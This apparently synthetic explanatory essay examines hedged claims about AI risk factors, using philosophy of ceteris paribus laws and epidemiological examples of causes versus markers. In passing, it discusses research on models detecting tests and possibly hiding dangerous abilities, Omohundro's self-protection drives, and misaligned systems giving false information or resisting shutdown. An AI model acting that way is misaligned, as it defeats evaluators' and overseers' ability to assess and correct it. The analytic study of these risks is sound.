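# Hedged claims about AI risk factors and what they predict beyond their evidence

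## What a hedged claim about an AI risk factor says

Researchers in AI safety, who study how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, make many claims about risk factors. A risk factor is a feature of an AI system or its surroundings whose presence or increase makes some harm more likely. These claims usually come with a hedge, a qualification that allows for exceptions, such as "other things being equal", "tends to" or "unless counteracted". Philosophers call hedged generalizations *ceteris paribus* laws, after the Latin for "other things being equal", and have debated them intensely since the 1980s, mostly with examples from economics, biology and psychology. They found a difficulty that also applies to claims about AI. A hedge protects a claim from counterexamples, but the more exceptions it allows, the less anyone can conclude from the claim about a system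 that nobody has examined.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) made an early claim that was much bolder than most. He argued that goal-seeking machines would come to protect themselves and acquire resources, and he called these drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) made a more experimental claim in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, that the larger a language model is, the more clearly its internal activity distinguishes a test from ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, gives an example of a risk factor in its glossary: "poor cybersecurity is a risk factor that could make it easier for malicious actors" to get hold of an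 AI system and misuse it.

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to generate, translate or summarise text. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, using examples. Model size is the number of parameters, which runs to billions or trillions in current general-purpose systems. A safety evaluation systematically tests what a model can do and how it tends to behave, before or after release. A model is misaligned if it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society at large intend.

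### The parts of a claim

A hedged claim about an AI risk factor has five parts: a factor, an outcome, a scope (the range of systems and settings for which the author asserts it), a hedge, and the supporting cases the author drew it from. The claim about awareness of testing is a good example because its source paper describes the procedure in enough detail to show where each part is firm and where it is loose.

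The factor is model size, and Chaudhary and colleagues covered a range from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. That part is firm.

The outcome measures how well a language model's internal activity separates prompts that resemble a test from prompts that resemble ordinary use. A language model processes its input in successive stages, or layers. The researchers gave each model 203 prompts of both kinds and recorded the activity in every layer. For each layer, they subtracted the average activity on the ordinary prompts from the average on the test prompts. The difference is a direction that serves as a probe, and the further a new prompt moves the model's activity in that direction, the more test-like the prompt scores. They then applied the probes to 400 prompts from another dataset and calculated how often a randomly chosen test prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary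 one. Guessing would give a figure of 0.5. The outcome is the distance of that figure from 0.5 in the best-performing layer.

Detecting a test is not itself a harm, but the worry is that a model which does so might conceal a dangerous ability. The paper's abstract moves straight from the probe scores to "forecasting deceptive behavior in future larger models". But the experiment measured only the scores, and a model could register the difference between a test and ordinary use and still behave identically in both. Anyone who wants to check the claim must first settle whether it concerns the probe scores or the deception.

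There are fewer supporting cases than it first appears. The abstract gives 15 models from four families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer makes by similar methods. The text names ten models from these families: five Gemma-3 models from Google, two Phi-3 models from Microsoft, two Llama-3.1 models from Meta, and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI. Phi-3 and Llama-3.1 each allow one comparison between sizes and GPT-OSS allows none, so most of the evidence about size within a family comes from Gemma.

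The paper's title mentions open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download, but its abstract extends the claim to "future larger models", with no upper limit. The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that many of the most advanced systems activate only part of their parameters for any given input, which makes consistent trends hard to establish, and that outsiders cannot look inside proprietary systems at all. It also describes the growth as a power law, which means that multiplying the size by some fixed number always multiplies the outcome by another fixed number. The outcome cannot exceed 0.5, because the underlying figure cannot exceed 1, so a rising power law must fail at some size, even if larger models keep scoring higher.

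The abstract states without a hedge that awareness "increases predictably with model size", but the paper reports exceptions. The researchers also tested Qwen-2.5 models from Alibaba, between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and their scores did not rise with size. They left these models out of the main analysis, citing earlier reports that Qwen's training data included benchmark questions. They also found that GPT-OSS-20B scored substantially higher with its default prompt format than with two alternatives. The evidence therefore supports a claim closer to "awareness of testing grows with size in model families without the Qwen anomaly, if each model gets a suitable prompt format".

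Omohundro's claim has the same five parts. Its scope is very broad ("sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design"), and its hedge is explicit. He supports it by deriving the drives from what it takes to pursue a goal, not by running experiments. A derivation can support a claim as well as an experiment can, but checking it means looking for a false premise rather than an unrepresentative sample.

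### Causes and markers

The term "risk factor" has a longer history in medicine, where its ambiguity has caused harm. *Behavior, nutrition and lifestyle in a comprehensive health and disease paradigm* traces the modern concept to the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of one Massachusetts town since 1948. Epidemiologists have since used the term both for causes, which alter the amount of disease when they change, and for markers, which accompany a disease and help to predict it but need not produce it.

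In *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"*, Schooling and Jones (2018) repeat the standard example of a predictor that is not a cause, yellow fingers. Smoking stains the fingers and causes lung cancer, so stained fingers are associated with cancer, but scrubbing them would not prevent it. They also give the example of high-density lipoprotein cholesterol, which predicts heart disease and which many researchers thought was worth treating. Establishing that it was a predictor and not a cause took more than 35 years of research, including the failure of an entire new class of drugs.

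Numbers can sometimes distinguish the two. According to *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action*, each standard deviation of measured C-reactive protein, a substance in the blood that rises with inflammation, is associated with a 33% higher risk of coronary heart disease. When researchers looked instead at people whose genes give them higher levels, they found no increase in risk (risk ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.13). The genetic comparison comes much closer to isolating the protein's own effect, because illness and diet don't change the genes people inherit.

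Some papers, such as *Failure to define low back pain as a disease or an episode*, reserve "risk factor" for causes and use "risk marker" for mere associations, but usage is generally looser. Reinhammar and Waernbaum (2025), in *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, reviewed 66 observational studies from leading medical journals, 59 of which used "risk factor". Journals often discourage causal language in such studies, and authors mostly comply, but several still discussed their risk factors as targets for action, which makes sense only for causes.

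Bengio and colleagues clearly mean causes. They define risk factors as "properties or conditions that can increase the likelihood or severity of harm", and they give mechanisms for their other claims of this type. They write that misalignment makes loss of human control over AI more likely because a misaligned system might give false information or resist shutdown to keep pursuing its goal. Competition worsens the conflict between speed and safety, in their account, because a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. But their definition is weak in another respect, because a factor that *can* increase harm need only do so somewhere. A single theft through poor security would make the glossary's example true, whatever happened at other companies.

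It is less clear that model size causes awareness of testing. Chaudhary and colleagues call it "a key driver", which is causal language, but they compared existing models rather than enlarging one and measuring the effect. Across families, those models differ in developer, training data and method as well as size. The comparisons within Gemma-3 are cleaner, but part of the rise in awareness could still come from the measurement. The researchers scored each model by its best layer, and larger models generally have more layers, which gives them more chances of a high score. Size may well be a cause, but on this evidence it might also be a marker for something that developers usually change along with it.

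If size were only a marker of risk, a regulator could still use it to choose which models to inspect first, but could not expect smaller size to make a model safer. Schooling and Jones point out, however, that a predictive model may fail in a new population because its predictors may correlate differently with the true causes there. Doctors often have to recalibrate the Framingham score, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease, before using it in other populations. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from internet searches, became inaccurate and stopped publishing estimates.

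Causal risk factors generalize better to new settings than factors that are only correlated with the outcome, but even a cause can have no effect in some settings. In Schooling and Jones's example, a campaign against smoking will not reduce lung cancer in a population of non-smokers. Likewise, poor cybersecurity adds little to the risk that someone steals a model's parameters if the developer has already made them available for anyone to download.

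### Three grades of commitment

Suppose, then, that an author asserts that awareness of testing grows with model size, other things being equal. She may be committing herself to any of three things:

  * The claim restates its supporting cases. In the models that she tested, the larger ones had the higher scores. Only a mistake in the data or the analysis could make this false.

  * The claim covers new cases of a tested kind. If someone trained another Gemma-3 model with 8 billion parameters by the same methods, its score should fall roughly between those of the 4-billion and 12-billion models.

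  * The claim covers new cases of an untested kind. A model ten times the size of any in the sample, or one with a different internal design or a new method of training, should also show more awareness than a smaller counterpart.

It is not always easy to tell whether a model is of a tested kind. The Qwen models had open weights and sizes well inside the range of the sample. If only those features count, they were of a tested kind, and the claim failed for them. But they may have been of an untested kind if what a model was trained on also counts. Researchers can reclassify an awkward case by redescribing it, so an author who wants credit for a prediction should say what counts as the same kind before the new results come in.

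The evidence needed also depends on the commitment. Careful measurement is enough for a restatement of the results. Extending the claim to new models of a tested kind requires a sample that represents that kind. No such sample exists for an untested kind, so extending the claim there requires some reason to think the relation will still hold, such as a known mechanism or a record of the same relation holding through similar changes.

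This last commitment matters most for AI and is also the hardest to support. A doctor usually applies a risk score to patients much like earlier ones. AI developers set out to build something unlike earlier systems, and they must make many of their decisions before the new system exists. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Such frameworks typically state in advance what a company will do once its models reach some level of capability. Bengio and colleagues also note that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, so a newer model may differ from its predecessor in much more than size. They judge the evidence insufficient to determine reliably whether, and how, the capabilities and propensities of today's systems would carry over into a future loss of control.

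An author can always retreat to the restatement, and sometimes that is the honest thing to do, but it gives very little help to someone who must decide now how to train or restrict the next model. If the author does mean to make a claim about that model, its meaning depends on the hedge, which philosophers read in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) begins by distinguishing two readings. On the comparative reading, the claim compares two cases that differ only in the factor and what it changes. For example, a rise in a driver's blood alcohol makes an accident more probable, given the same driver, car and road. On the exclusive reading, the claim describes what happens when interfering factors are absent, as planets move in ellipses if no force but the sun's acts on them appreciably. Other philosophers take a hedged law to describe a tendency,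 a contribution that the factor makes even where something else prevents the outcome. Others take it to describe an invariant relation, one that still holds when the factor or the background changes within some range. Still others take it to mean that the outcome *normally* follows, which one version defines as a high probability. Economists also state laws that hold under the assumptions of a model, such as perfect competition, whether or not any real market meets them.

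## "Other things being equal" as a comparison between two systems

"Other things being equal" literally describes a comparison, since things can only be equal to other things. In *Ceteris Paribus Laws: Classification and Deconstruction* (2002), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz based his definition of comparative laws on this literal meaning and distinguished them from exclusive laws, which he divided into three kinds. The first lists the factors that must be absent, the second rules out all interference without listing it, and the third describes only what normally happens. Schurz argued that evidence can test all of these except the second kind of exclusive law, which he called almost vacuous. A law can be both comparative and exclusive. When economists say that rising demand raises prices, they assume that supply stays the same and that no regulation stops prices from rising.

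*Ceteris paribus* has other possible translations. In *How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie*, Keil mentions one by the philosopher Joseph that matches the exclusive reading, in which other factors are absent rather than constant. A comparison only requires other factors to be the same for both systems. Comparing two drivers on the same icy road is fair, even though the ice makes both more likely to crash.

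In Schurz's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a comparative law is a claim that an increase in a factor X leads to an increase (or a decrease) in an outcome Y, provided that every X-independent variable keeps the same value. A variable is X-independent if X has no causal influence on it. The claim is meaningful even if nobody knows what all these variables are. Some comparative laws give the size of the change in Y, as when a gas expands in proportion to its temperature. Others give only its direction, as with alcohol and car accidents, and many claims about AI risk factors are of this kind.

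### What the two cases must share

In the driving example, people drink more at night, and night driving is dangerous for other reasons too, so a fair comparison needs two drivers at the same hour. The hour is X-independent even though it is a cause of drinking, because drinking doesn't change the time. Reaction time is not X-independent, because alcohol slows reactions, which is one of the ways it causes accidents. Comparing a drunk driver with a sober one who reacts just as slowly would therefore miss much of the harm alcohol does.

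Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, gave the general reason for letting such consequences vary. Researchers will overestimate the likelihood of an effect if they look only at cases where all the necessary steps between cause and effect have occurred, and underestimate it if they look only at cases where those steps are missing.

Model size is a harder case because larger models are usually trained on more data and are usually more capable. It is unclear whether someone comparing a small model with a large one should hold training data or capability equal.

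Capability largely results from size, so a comparison of large and small models should let it vary. To hold it equal, a researcher would have to find an unusually weak large model or an unusually strong small one, and would then leave out any harm that large models do because they are more capable.

Whether the two models should have the same training data depends on what "size" means. Adding parameters to a model does not add text to its training set, so if the factor is the number of parameters, both models should learn from the same data. But a developer who decides to build a larger model will usually decide to train it on more data too. If the factor is that decision, the larger model should have the extra data that results from it. These are different claims, and either could be true without the other. A regulator considering a cap on the number of parameters needs to know what parameters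 do by themselves, because developers could respond to the cap by training small models on more data. Someone who wants to anticipate next year's larger model needs to know the effect of the whole decision, including the extra data.

Even the rule about consequences is imprecise. Cartwright admitted that her version exempts any factor that the cause *may* produce, including on occasions when something else produced it. For example, a model can be capable because it is large or because its developer used better methods. Ideally, a comparison would let capability vary only to the extent that size was responsible for it, but a test score doesn't show how much of a model's capability came from its size.

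Sometimes there is a good reason to hold a consequence equal anyway. Weinberger discusses the standard example of the contraceptive pill in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*. The pill can cause thrombosis, or blood clots, through a chemical in the blood, but it also prevents pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor for thrombosis. Comparing women who take the pill with women who don't gives its net effect, whereas holding pregnancy equal isolates the effect through the blood. Similarly, "larger models are more dangerous even at equal capability" is a legitimate claim, but it concerns only the ways size leads to harm other than through capability. It could be false even if larger models were much more dangerous overall.

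### Claims for every background and claims for some

The background is the set of values of all the X-independent variables. In a comparative claim, raising X is supposed to change Y in the stated direction when the background is the same in both cases. The claim is unrestricted if it is meant to hold for every background and restricted if it is meant to hold only for some. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives Newton's force law as a rare example of an unrestricted claim that is true: increasing one of the forces on a body increases its acceleration, whatever its mass and the other forces. The claim about drunk drivers is restricted because it assumes psychologically normal conditions, and even the law about gases holds only for gases that are close to ideal.

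Schurz proved that when several independent variables jointly determine Y, an unrestricted comparative law connects one of them with Y if and only if the variables do not interact in producing Y. He defines interaction in a technical sense. In systems of even moderate complexity, causes usually interact, so most true comparative claims about such systems are restricted.

In the broad sense that Weinberger uses, X and Z interact when the size of X's effect on Y depends on Z. For example, striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen. A claim that gives only a direction fails if some background cancels or reverses the effect, but it holds if only the magnitude of the effect varies. If model size added 4 percentage points of risk in one background and 1 in another, "larger models are riskier" would be true in both.

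In an invented example, a researcher asks several models dangerous questions and records how often each gives a harmful answer. Some of the models have had safety training, which here means further training to refuse such questions.

| Invented risk of a harmful answer | Small model | Large model | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 2% | 6% | up 4 points |
| With safety training | 2% | 1% | down 1 point |

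Each row compares a smaller and a larger model with the same safety training. The larger model's risk is 4 points higher without safety training but 1 point lower with it, perhaps because the larger model learns better what to refuse. The claim that larger models give more harmful answers, other things being equal, is therefore false in general but true of models without safety training.

Confounding occurs when another cause of the outcome differs along with the factor and distorts the comparison. If developers gave safety training to all their large models and none of their small ones, an observer who ignored the training would be comparing diagonally, with 2% in small models and 1% in large ones, and might conclude that size by itself makes models safer. Holding safety training equal removes the confounding but not the interaction, because the effect of size really is different in the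 two rows.

In *Ceteris Paribus and Ceteris Rectis Laws* (2014), Schurz contrasted "all others being equal", which covers all values of the remaining variables, with the much weaker "all others being right", which requires only that the relation holds for some values. The top row of the table would be enough to make it true that larger models give more harmful answers, other things being right. Bengio and colleagues' definition of a risk factor, as something that *can* increase harm, is about as weak. A restricted claim is much more useful if it states its restriction, because a developer can learn which models to worry about from "among models without safety training" but not from "in the right conditions".

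### Raising the probability everywhere or on average

Throughout the 1980s, philosophers used examples from medicine to argue about whether a factor still counts as a cause of a harm when its effect differs between background conditions.

Cartwright held that a cause raises the probability of its effect in every background. Let C be the cause, E the effect and K one complete setting of all the other causes of E, leaving out those that C itself produces. Then C causes E if and only if

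P(E given C and K) > P(E given K), for every possible K.

Her reason was that averages can hide a cause's effect. Suppose smoking causes heart disease, exercise prevents it more strongly, and smokers happen to exercise much more than nonsmokers. Heart disease could then be rarer among smokers than among nonsmokers, even though smoking raises the risk both for people who exercise and for people who don't. Comparing smokers with nonsmokers within each of those two groups would reveal the harm.

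The groups used in a comparison have to differ in something that affects the outcome. Cartwright used the example of the graduate school at Berkeley, which had rejected a larger proportion of women than of men. In most of its 85 departments, women's chances of admission were about the same as men's, and in some they were better. The women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. That counts as a defence against a charge of discrimination, because the choice of department affects the chance of rejection. Sorting the applicants by roller skating skill would not have provided a defence, even if it had made the difference disappear. Someone who divides a set of AI models into groups in enough ways will probably find a grouping that makes an unwelcome trend disappear, so there should be a causal reason for the grouping.

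Cartwright dealt with interactions by splitting a causal claim into separate claims for different combinations of causes. Swallowing an acid can kill, and so can swallowing an alkali, but swallowing both may do no harm. She counted three separate truths here: acid without alkali causes death, alkali without acid causes death, and the two together do not. She argued that this method doesn't let just any factor count as a cause by limiting the claim to the cases where the effect occurred, because an interaction requires another causal factor that is present just when the effect fails, and often no such factor exists.

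Ellery Eells defended a similar view but made it relative to a population. In his 1991 account, a factor is a positive cause in a population if it raises the probability of the effect in every background found there, and "mixed" if it raises the probability in some and lowers it in others. In the invented table, size is a mixed factor for models as a whole, a positive one for models without safety training, and a negative one for models with it. Cartwright's rule might not require anyone to hold safety training fixed, because safety training makes no difference to the small model and so doesn't count as preventing harmful answers on her strict test. Eells added a requirement to hold interacting factors fixed whether or not they are causes in their own right, which covers safety training here.

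John Dupré thought the demand for agreement between backgrounds was a mistake. Dupré (1990), in *Probabilistic Causality*, imagines that smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 12 on average but protects a small minority of people with an unusual constitution. On the every-background view, "smoking causes lung cancer" would then be strictly false. And since nobody can rule out such a minority, nobody would have good reason to believe the claim even if it were true.

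He also pointed out that backgrounds multiply quickly, since n relevant factors, each either present or absent, give 2ⁿ combinations. Thirty-one factors would give about two billion backgrounds, the same order of magnitude as the number of people alive, so a typical background would contain about one person. AI researchers run out of cases much sooner. Four yes-or-no factors make 16 backgrounds, one more than the 15 models in the abstract of Chaudhary and colleagues' study of evaluation awareness.

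Dupré proposed that a cause need only raise the probability of its effect in a fair sample, one with the same mix of backgrounds as the population. Christopher Hitchcock, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique*, writes this as an average, with each background weighted by how common it is. Suppose half the models of each size have had safety training. The average risk is then (6% + 1%) ÷ 2 = 3.5% in large models, against 2% in small ones. Size raises the average risk by 1.5 percentage points, so Dupré would call it a cause. If more than four-fifths of models had safety training, size would lower the average risk instead.

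Eells objected that whether smoking causes heart attacks should not depend on how many people happen to exercise, and he dismissed average effect as "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". Dupré saw nothing wrong with this dependence. He replied that smoking might have protected the heart if people's biochemistry were different, and that their biochemistry is as much an accident as their exercise habits. He also thought it arbitrary to care so much about background conditions that reverse an effect while ignoring those that merely weaken it. In his view, discovering a group in which smoking is protective adds to the general claim without refuting it.

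Hitchcock concludes that the two sides agree about which factors matter and disagree mostly about how to use the word "cause". Weinberger goes further, arguing that the dispute came from conflating confounding with variation between backgrounds. Suppose that exercise cuts the risk of heart disease by 0.2 for people with a family history of it and by 0.1 for everyone else, and that a quarter of the population has such a history. If nothing confounds the comparison, researchers can measure the average effect, 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.125, in a random sample without recording family histories or first deciding whether exercise has the same effect on everyone.

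Weinberger seems right about measurement, but someone who reads a claim about AI risk still needs to know which kind of effect it reports. An average of 1.5 points describes neither row of the table. A developer who knows that its next model will have safety training should use the row for such models instead of the average. An average is useful when the background is unknown or varied, for example to an official setting one rule for a whole industry. Cartwright used averages this way herself. She weighted each possible background by its probability to judge whether an action is a good strategy for someone whose background isn't settled, such as a person deciding whether to smoke before knowing whether they will exercise.

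### Testing a comparison without a list

Randomised experiments can test a comparative claim, even though its definition mentions *all* the X-independent variables. Researchers split a sample into two groups at random, raise X in one, and compare Y. Because the split is random, the groups will have roughly the same mix of every X-independent variable, including those nobody has thought of.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether longer tasks make a model more likely to disobey its instructions. She could write a short and a long version of each of 1,000 tasks and toss a coin to decide which version of each the model gets. The two groups would contain similar proportions of easy tasks, badly worded tasks and so on, without her having to classify any of them.

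As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, a positive result strongly confirms the claim only for the population that supplied the sample. Here, that population is tasks for one model. Ten thousand more tasks would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate for that model. Confirming the unrestricted claim would take experiments in many populations with different mixes of backgrounds. A clear negative result in even one population, however, counts strongly against the unrestricted claim, because if Y rises with X in every background, it must also rise in any mixture of them. The same result is weaker evidence against a restricted claim, because opposite effects in two backgrounds may have cancelled out.

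Another weakness of randomisation is that raising X may also change something else. In the encyclopedia's example, pupils do better under a new teaching method, but only because its novelty has motivated their teachers. Similarly, the long tasks might contain a greater number of ambiguous instructions because they contain more instructions overall. That spoils the experiment if the author's claim was about length alone, but not if the claim includes ambiguity as part of what makes long tasks risky.

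Other risk factors are much harder to randomise. For model size, someone would have to draw up a large number of training plans, assign each at random to a small or a large model, and pay for all the training. Nobody can assign companies at random to more or less competition. Researchers then have to use the cases that already exist and adjust for differences between them, usually by regression. A simple regression model has the form

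Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + error,

where b₁ estimates how much Y changes when X₁ rises by one unit and the other listed variables stay the same. They stay the same only in the equation, and may well have varied together in the real cases.

In *Ceteris Paribus-Laws: A Naturalistic Account*, the philosopher Robert Kowalenko proposes taking the hedge from such a model, so that "other things" means the variables the researchers controlled for. His main example is the claim that smoking during pregnancy harms babies' lungs. Three studies measured the time a newborn's outward breath takes to reach its fastest flow, as a fraction of the whole breath out. A lower fraction generally means worse lungs. In an Australian study, the fraction was lower by 0.049 when the mother smoked more than ten cigarettes a day. The drop was 0.04 in a Norwegian study that also counted passive smoking, and 0.057 for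 any smoking in a British study of premature babies. The Norwegian researchers controlled for age, sex, birth weight, length, the mother's education, family income and parental allergies, among other variables, and on Kowalenko's proposal these are the "other things" in their claim.

Kowalenko sets three conditions for a law of this kind. The outcome must follow when the factor and the controlled conditions are both present, neither may be enough alone, and the controlled conditions must come from a suitable regression model of the evidence. Such a claim is testable. The Norwegian claim would still stand if a later study found no effect but its smokers' babies differed in birth weight from the other babies, because birth weight is one of the controlled conditions. If all the controlled conditions held and the effect was still missing, the researchers would have to check their data or change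 the model. Kowalenko takes the hedge to imply that all other factors are irrelevant as far as anyone yet knows.

This makes the hedge usefully definite, but it can only be as good as the regression. If the researchers fitted the simple equation to the invented table, with equal numbers of models in each cell and separate terms for size and safety training, they would estimate that size adds 1.5 points of risk "holding safety training constant". That is wrong for both kinds of model, since risk rises by 4 points with size in one and falls by 1 in the other. To recover those two effects, they would need an extra term for the combination of size and safety training.

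Kowalenko also raises a problem that he says he cannot yet solve. The three smoking studies controlled for different things, so their claims have different hedges. The US Surgeon General combined them into one conclusion, that smoking in pregnancy reduces infants' lung function, but it isn't clear what the hedge on that conclusion would be. Combining the studies' lists of conditions won't work, because with enough studies one list may require a condition that another excludes. The same problem arises when a survey merges many experiments on AI models into the claim that some factor raises risk, other things being equal.

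## Whether an "unless something interferes" clause leaves anything to test

On the exclusive reading, a hedged claim has the form "A leads to B, provided that nothing disturbs the process", and doesn't compare two systems. An example is Omohundro's claim that AI systems will protect themselves unless someone counteracts the drive to do so. Suppose someone also claims that AI models disobey their instructions on long tasks unless something interferes. If a developer adds a program that repeats the instructions every few minutes, the claim doesn't apply to that developer's model, because the program counts as interference.

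A claim with an "unless something interferes" clause is easy to test if its author lists the interfering factors, for example "unless the developer repeats the instructions or splits the task into short pieces". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls hedges with such a list definite and those without one indefinite. Most of the philosophical debate concerns indefinite hedges, because many useful generalizations have no complete list of exceptions. For example, birds can fly unless they are penguins, have a broken wing or are covered in oil, and a longer list would probably still miss some exceptions.

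Some lists of exceptions only look endless. The philosopher Marc Lange gave the example of a metal bar, which lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature unless someone is hammering on its end, has encased it in something rigid, and so on. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) replied in *Ceteris Paribus Lost* that physicists can cover all of these cases with one condition, that no external stress acts on the bar's boundary. They call a hedge lazy if its author could spell it out but doesn't bother. Someone who knew exactly why models disobey on long tasks might find a similarly short condition, but until then the list of exceptions stays open.

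### False without the clause, empty with it

Lange set out the problem in 1993 as a dilemma. Without a hedge, "models disobey their instructions on long tasks" is false as soon as one model obeys throughout a long task. Listing exceptions doesn't help for long, because the next obedient model may obey for a reason that isn't on the list. A writer could instead add "unless something interferes". But if "something" covers anything that might stop a model from disobeying, the claim means only that models disobey on long tasks except when they don't. That would be true even if every model always obeyed, and so would the opposite claim, that models *obey* on long tasks unless something interferes.

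Lange credited the dilemma to Carl Hempel, who had written about such clauses in 1988. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, argue that Hempel had a different problem in mind. He was discussing the assumptions physicists make when they apply a theory to a particular case, such as that only gravity acts on the planets. Physicists can state this assumption completely in the terms of Newton's theory, by saying that the total force on each body equals the gravitational force on it. Earman and Roberts conclude that the laws of fundamental physics need no hedge, and that the dilemma arises in fields such as economics and psychology, where events outside the field's subject matter can make any generalization fail. Research on AI risk is in the same position as economics, because a power cut or a new law can change what an AI system does, and neither is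 a fact about the model.

### Explaining every exception

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, thought that a more basic science could in principle complete a hedged law. A psychological state such as thirst can take different physical forms in different people, which he called its realizers. A *completer* is a further condition that guarantees the outcome when combined with a realizer, though neither guarantees it alone. On the simplest version of his view, a hedged law is true if every realizer has a completer. The invented claim would then be true if, however a model represents a long task internally, some further condition would make it certain to disobey.

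Stephen Schiffer objected that the realizers of a mental state may differ so much that it is very unlikely that all of them have completers. Fodor (1991) therefore relaxed the requirement, so that a realizer could lack a completer for one law as long as it had completers for many other laws about the same state. Mott (1992) showed that this change admits the law that thirsty people eat salt, other things being equal. There may be no condition under which thirst guarantees that someone eats salt, but thirst has completers in plenty of other laws, which is enough on Fodor's revised view. Requiring that enough realizers have completers for eating salt in particular can block the example. Even then, the theory requires only that some completing condition exists, without specifying it.

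Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey (1995) shifted attention from hidden conditions to exceptions. They compared a hedge to a cheque, because anyone who asserts a hedged law promises to explain each failure by citing something independent of the law. If they can't, the cheque was no good. Pietroski and Rey set three conditions for a law of the form "other things being equal, As are Bs". First, A and B must be the kind of properties that can appear in laws, which rules out artificially constructed ones. Second, whenever A occurs without B, some factor for which there is independent evidence must explain why B is missing. Third, the law must help explain at least one case, either by helping to explain why B occurred or by being part of such an explanation of why it didn't.

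An "unless something interferes" clause leaves something to test mainly because there must be independent evidence of the interference. Suppose a model obeys throughout a long task, and its developer says that a reminder program was running. The program's log would confirm this, and the program would also explain why the same sentence appears forty times in the transcript. If the developer instead credits the model's "natural resilience", and the only sign of resilience is that the model obeyed, the explanation does not meet the requirement.

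This is a sensible rule for exceptions, but it isn't enough to give a law content. Earman and Roberts pointed out that "other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity" satisfies all three conditions. A rubber ball's molecular structure explains why it doesn't conduct, and also explains some of its thermal properties. The same goes for every other sphere that doesn't conduct. Shape is irrelevant to whether a body conducts, but the conditions don't require it to be relevant. One could add that A must be relevant to B, but Earman and Roberts suspect that we understand this sort of relevance only through our idea of a law, which would make the definition circular. A similar claim about AI would be that models with an odd number of layers disobey on long tasks, unless something interferes. Any such model that obeys presumably does so for some discoverable reason.

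Schurz proved how little the conditions leave. On Pietroski and Rey's account, he showed, "other things being equal, As are Bs" is equivalent to the following. For every case of A, whether or not B occurs, there is some condition C such that either

all cases of A with C are B, or all cases of A with C are not B.

This amounts to saying that whatever happens after A has a deterministic cause that someone could identify independently. The formula treats B and its absence alike, so it expresses no particular connection between A and B. Schurz's example is "if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo". Usually she won't, but there will be an explanation, such as there being no kangaroo there. James Woodward found that the same theories allow a law that all charged particles accelerate at *n* metres per second squared, for any value of *n*. The conditions are also too strict, because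 a hedged law fails them wherever the outcome is partly random, even if A makes B more likely.

### What a field already knows

Lange thinks the dilemma overlooks how specialists use hedges. In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (Lange, 2002), he describes Jones, who claims that he can run a four-minute mile, other things being equal. When Jones fails, he explains that he didn't mean on a muddy track, with an injured leg or in any similar circumstances. He then fails again on a good track and in good health, and maintains that running on the third Sunday in March is relevantly similar to running on a muddy track. By then, his hedge clearly has no definite meaning.

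Chemists, on the other hand, can use an open-ended hedge. The law of definite proportions is that a chemical compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by mass, unless it is like ruby or polyoxyethylene "or something like that". In ruby, chromium atoms randomly take the place of aluminium atoms, so one sample may have five times as much chromium as another for the same mass of oxygen. Polyoxyethylene is a chain molecule that comes in different lengths. A chemist who knows this can argue, without first checking whether their proportions vary, that olivine is an exception for the same reason as ruby, and nylon for the same reason as polyoxyethylene. Jones has no such argument about Sundays in March.

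Lange adds that specialists can ignore factors that are too rare or too weak to matter for their purposes. Economists don't need to mention that a giant comet could stop prices from responding to supply. This is reasonable, but it makes the meaning of a hedge depend on what people use the claim for, and those uses vary widely in AI safety. A failure in one long task out of 10,000 may be negligible for a company whose model drafts letters, but not for one whose model controls a power station.

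Earman and Roberts had already objected to an earlier version of Lange's view. They argued that a community could quietly change what it counts as interference whenever awkward data arrive, and that its members' agreement wouldn't make their tests genuine. Astrologers, for example, defend the link between birth time and personality by saying that only qualified practitioners know when it holds. Lange replied that precise wording offers no guarantee either. In his example, chemists write "unless the compound is a network solid or a polymer" and then come across DNA, whose proportions also vary. They could unanimously misclassify it as a polymer. In his view, they stay honest because someone can point out that the standard examples of polymers consist of many *identical* units, whereas DNA does not.

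Lange's defence works best in a field with well-understood standard examples. Chemists know in atomic detail why ruby is an exception. If researchers don't yet know why models disobey on long tasks, they have much less basis for judging whether a new exception resembles the old ones.

### "Normally" and "most"

None of these theories requires that the undisturbed case be common. Both "no tyre blows out, unless something interferes" and "there are no clouds in the sky, unless something interferes" would satisfy them. Some philosophers therefore read the hedge as "normally". Schurz argues that "As are normally Bs" implies "most As are Bs", which makes the claim testable by counting. If researchers gave models 1,000 representative long tasks and the models disobeyed in only 300 of them, "models normally disobey on long tasks" would be false.

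Schurz uses evolution to justify the step from "normally" to "most". Living things have to stay within certain states to survive, and natural selection has given them mechanisms that usually keep them there. If most members of a normally flying bird species couldn't fly, the species would have died out. He extends the argument to cultural evolution and its products, but it helps little with AI risks. Selection by developers might explain why most AI products do what customers want, but not why some harmful behaviour would be normal. A new kind of model also has no history of selection.

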